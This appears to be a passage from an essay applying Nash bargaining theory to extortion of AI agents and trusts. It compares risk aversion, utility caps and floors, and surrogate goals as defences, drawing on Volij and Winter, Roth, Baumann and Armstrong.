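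Rausser and Simon add that, in Nash's theory, a bargainer's attitude to risk matters only for gambles that could end in a breakdown or another outcome worse than the deal he would otherwise reach. They show that for any bargainer there is another who is more averse to every gamble except those that risk a breakdown or something nearly as bad, and who still gets better terms against every opponent.

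A ceiling need not make the victim pay more if it is high enough. Suppose his utility rises linearly up to $70 and is flat above that. He would have kept $60 without the ceiling, so he still pays $40. With the ceiling at $50, he wouldn't mind giving up everything above $50, so he would pay $50. A designer who wanted a ceiling could avoid this extra payment by keeping the function linear up to the level at which the agent would settle, though that level is different for every threat.

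A curved ceiling hurts the victim, but in this example a floor does not lower his average payment if the two sides can agree on a lottery, as Nash allowed. If the victim's utility is flat below $20, he loses only 80 units of utility when he loses everything, and the formula gives a fixed payment of (80 − 20)/2, or $30. But the floor also makes some gambles attractive to him, so some lotteries are better for both sides than that payment. The lottery with the largest product of the two sides' gains gives him a 60% chance of keeping all his money and a 40% chance of handing it all over. On average he pays $40, the same as without a floor.

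Neither moving the floor nor replacing it with a smooth convex curve changes this lottery. Volij and Winter mention a similar case in which two risk-loving people bargain over a dollar, and Nash's solution has them toss a coin for the whole dollar, however much they like risk. The trust's cap on its forest doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't change the trust's attitude to gambling with money.

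Volij and Winter also question whether risk aversion explains the higher payment, since a deal to hand over $66.50 involves no risk. They examine Menahem Yaari's alternative theory of choice, in which utility is always linear in money and caution comes from how a person weights probabilities. In that theory, making risk-averse bargainers more cautious doesn't change how they divide the money. An AI that was cautious in Yaari's way would settle with this threatener for $40, but it would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which CARA satisfies.

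### When the deal itself is risky

Risk aversion can also help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave someone worse off than no agreement. The more risk-averse that person is, the better the terms he needs to accept the risk.

A victim is in this position if the threatener might take his money and punish him anyway. Suppose he has more than $100, so that he could lose both the payment and the threatened $100. The table shows how much he pays if he thinks there is some chance of a double-cross. (His wealth doesn't otherwise matter, because it cancels out under both utility functions.)

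| Chance of a double-cross | Linear victim pays | CARA victim pays (α = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $66.50 |
| 3% | $39 | $39 |
| 10% | $36 | $23 |

A 10% chance of a double-cross reduces the linear victim's payment by a tenth and the CARA victim's by about two thirds. The CARA victim's utility falls faster as losses grow, and paying but being punished anyway is the largest loss, so even a small chance of it greatly reduces what he will pay. A threatener facing such a victim can therefore gain a great deal from a reputation for keeping his word.

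Three experiments in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) supported both predictions. Risk aversion was a disadvantage unless the agreement could turn out worse than no agreement, though the effects may be modest at the payoffs used. An AI with a CARA utility function is still an attractive target for an extortionist who can prove that he will keep his side of the bargain.

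### Would threateners punish a cap?

Every cap that works makes someone's threats less profitable. Baumann calls a change to an agent's values threatener-hostile if it makes threats against the agent less attractive, threatener-friendly if it makes them more attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. Rescaling is neutral. A cap of 500 on the forest is also neutral when the arsonist would prepare only 200 units. The cap of 60 is hostile because it reduces his profit from 80 to 24.

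Baumann worries that threateners may punish hostile changes to discourage others from making them. They would target what the agent originally cared about, because that is what could deter it while it was still deciding whether to change. He also rejects friendly changes, because they help extortionists gain resources and extortion destroys value overall. That leaves neutral changes, such as a well-matched surrogate goal, which give nobody a reason to retaliate.

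A threat to punish someone for adopting a cap also has a critical risk. Suppose the arsonist warns the trust that he will burn the whole forest, worth 200, if it adopts a cap of 60. The trust expects to lose 100 without the cap, 30 if it adopts the cap and he doesn't retaliate, and 200 if he burns the forest. Its critical risk is (100 − 30)/(200 − 30), or about 41%, so it should give up the cap only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is higher than that.

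If the threatener deals only with this trust, he seems unlikely to burn the forest to punish it for adopting the cap, because he would lose the 30 he could still extract. Punishment makes sense for a threatener with many potential victims who are all considering a cap and will notice what happens to the first one to adopt it. Baumann says that his argument isn't decisive and that some hostile measures, such as a firm commitment never to give in, may be valuable.

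The worry is more serious for an agent with no floor, which would benefit most from a bound but is also the easiest to frighten out of adopting one. Consider Armstrong's AI before its designers add the floor just below extinction. A torment threat with 1% credibility can take all 100 units the AI has to give, and the floor would reduce that to about 10. But the threatener could also threaten to torment everyone if the AI adopts a floor. The AI still counts torment as a loss of a million units, and the floor would save it only about 90, so its critical risk for giving up the floor is about 90 in a million. The threatener's 1% credibility is over a hundred times higher than that.

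Designers can avoid this by building in the floor before the AI meets any threateners, as Baumann suggests for surrogate goals. A threatener could still try to frighten the designers, but he would have to know of their plans in time.

A neutral change also has a drawback, because the victim keeps paying. With a surrogate goal, the trust would still hand over 100, rather than the 30 it would hand over with a cap, and the arsonist could use the difference to prepare his next threat. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is making the threats. A threatener with 50% credibility has no reason to object to a loose floor such as Armstrong's, because it leaves his torment threats as profitable as before. Only threateners with little credibility lose by it, and if the floor is in place from the start, their threats of retaliation are no more effective than their other threats.

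For a loose floor like this, I think the protection outweighs the risk of punishment. A cap tight enough to hurt credible threateners is harder to defend, because those threateners could really retaliate and because the trust would also neglect its forest. Baumann advises adopting a surrogate goal before taking any hostile measure, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate.
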